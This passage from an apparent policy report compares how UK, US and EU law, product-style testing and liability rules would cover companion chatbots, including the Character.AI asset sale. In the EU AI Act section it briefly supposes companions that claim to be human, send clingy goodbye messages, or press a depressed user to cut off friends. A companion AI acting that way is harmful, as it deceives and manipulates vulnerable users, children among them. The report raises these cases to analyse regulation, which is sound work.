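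*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (Character.AI Team, 2026) says that the buyer will keep running the app and needs the data so that people can keep their characters and chat histories. For someone attached to a character, that is much better than the app shutting down. The company also says that no under-18 accounts or data will go to the buyer. But it can exclude only the children it has identified, so the account and data of a 15-year-old who claimed to be 20 and got past its age checks would still be transferred.

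The sale shows an advantage of statutes over settlements and promises. A new owner might abandon a voluntary safety feature, but California's companion chatbot law would bind the owner from the day it took over.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers companion chatbots whether or not their users can share anything. It applies to companies outside the EU that put an AI system on the EU market. A provider that releases an app under its own name has duties even if the app is built on someone else's model.

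Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers to design chatbots so that people are informed by their first interaction that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. A clear notice at sign-up would probably be enough, so the Act may do little about a character that claims to be human three weeks later. Washington's rule addresses such claims more directly.

Article 5, in force since 2 February 2025, bans some kinds of manipulation. One ban covers AI that uses "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" to distort a person's behaviour. It applies if the system impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to do something they would not otherwise have done, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

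A single "Before you go" message would not meet that test. A companion that pressed a depressed user to stop seeing friends might meet it, if the harm was serious enough. The ban covers techniques that have either the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour, which avoids some of the difficulty over intent in UK law. A provider could still argue that its techniques were not "purposefully" manipulative, especially if nobody had planned the clingy behaviour.

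Another ban in the same article, which does not use that word, covers AI that exploits a person's vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, again with the objective or effect of distorting behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. This ban better fits a companion that manipulates a child. Loneliness is not on the list, and it is uncertain whether a court would count it as a "social situation".

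The EU's maximum fines are lower for small companies than the UK's. The maximum for banned practices is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company and whichever is lower for a small or medium-sized one. A companion company with a turnover of €2 million would therefore face a maximum fine of €140,000 for a banned practice, or €60,000 for failing to tell users that they were talking to AI. This limit gives a founder a much clearer idea of the worst case than the Online Safety Act's £18 million cap.

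National authorities enforce these rules on companion apps, and some governments were late to appoint theirs. The authorities will also have to prove distortion and significant harm, which is much harder than finding that a website has no age check.

### Testing chatbots like goods

In autumn 2026, people in the UK began to discuss whether chatbot companies, like toy companies, should have to make sure their products are safe before selling them. The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) examined ten gaps in AI regulation, including safety evidence before release, independent checks on companies' safety claims, and a power to stop a system. It focused mainly on the most capable general-purpose models. Companion chatbots have a narrower purpose, so they would be easier to test in some ways.

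The Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 lets ministers make safety rules for products, but it defines a product as a "tangible item", which excludes companion apps. The rules could cover an AI teddy bear but not an app with the same voice, model and personality, even if a child could talk to the same character through either. To cover the app, Parliament would have to change the definition or write a separate law for software.

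If companions had to pass a standard test before release, a small company would at least know how much safety work was enough. A laboratory could test every companion with the same simulated users and check how it handled a suicidal message, a goodbye or a sincere question about whether it was human.

The comparison with goods is limited because companion chatbots can change after release, while dolls from a production line are nearly identical and stay that way. A companion changes whenever the supplier updates the model, the developer edits the system prompt or a user adds a backstory, so a certificate issued in March might not be a reliable guide to the app in June. Repeating the full test after every update could cost a small company more than it earns, so a regulator would need a cheaper test for minor changes and would still have to check apps after release.

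Imports would be another problem because foreign chatbots reach users over the internet, so officials can't stop them at a port as they can a container of unsafe toys. App stores could refuse companions without a certificate, but that wouldn't block companions that run only on the web.

Part of the testing duty could fall on the company that supplies the model. The Joint Committee on Human Rights complains in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that powerful developers are too free to pass liability to the businesses that use their systems, even though those businesses often have fewer resources and are less able to prevent harm. Many companion providers are in that position. But a developer cannot foresee every character its customers will build, so companion providers should remain responsible for their own prompts, memory and filters.

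The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person seeking compensation has to prove the defect, the damage and that one caused the other, but not that the company was at fault. Damage includes medically recognised harm to mental health. The directive could help a family show that a companion chatbot was unsafe, but it doesn't improve their chance of being paid if the company has no money.

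### How the approaches compare

In the table, relational harm means harm from the relationship itself, such as dependence or manipulation, even when each message is lawful.

| Approach | Does it cover a private text companion? | Relational harm | Age | Small and foreign firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Online Safety Act | No, until ministers extend it | Hardly at all | Strict checks, mainly for pornography and other content most harmful to children | Covers them, but fines abroad are hard to collect |
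| US companion laws | Yes | Reminders for some users; most states restrict manipulation of children | Usually depends on what the provider knows | Basic duties are cheap; strongest against firms based in the US |
| Data protection | Yes | Only indirectly | Can require checks, as in the Replika case | An urgent order can suspend a service quickly; fines are slow |
| US consumer protection and private suits | Yes | Can consider a whole relationship, but usually after the harm | Case by case | Work best against companies that can pay |
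| EU AI Act | Yes | Only manipulation likely to cause significant harm | Bans exploiting children's vulnerability, but requires no age check | Covers foreign firms; lower maximum fines for small ones |
| Product-style testing | Not under the UK's present definition | Possible, if tests simulate long relationships | Could test how a companion treats a child | Repeated tests may cost too much; web-only apps could avoid them |
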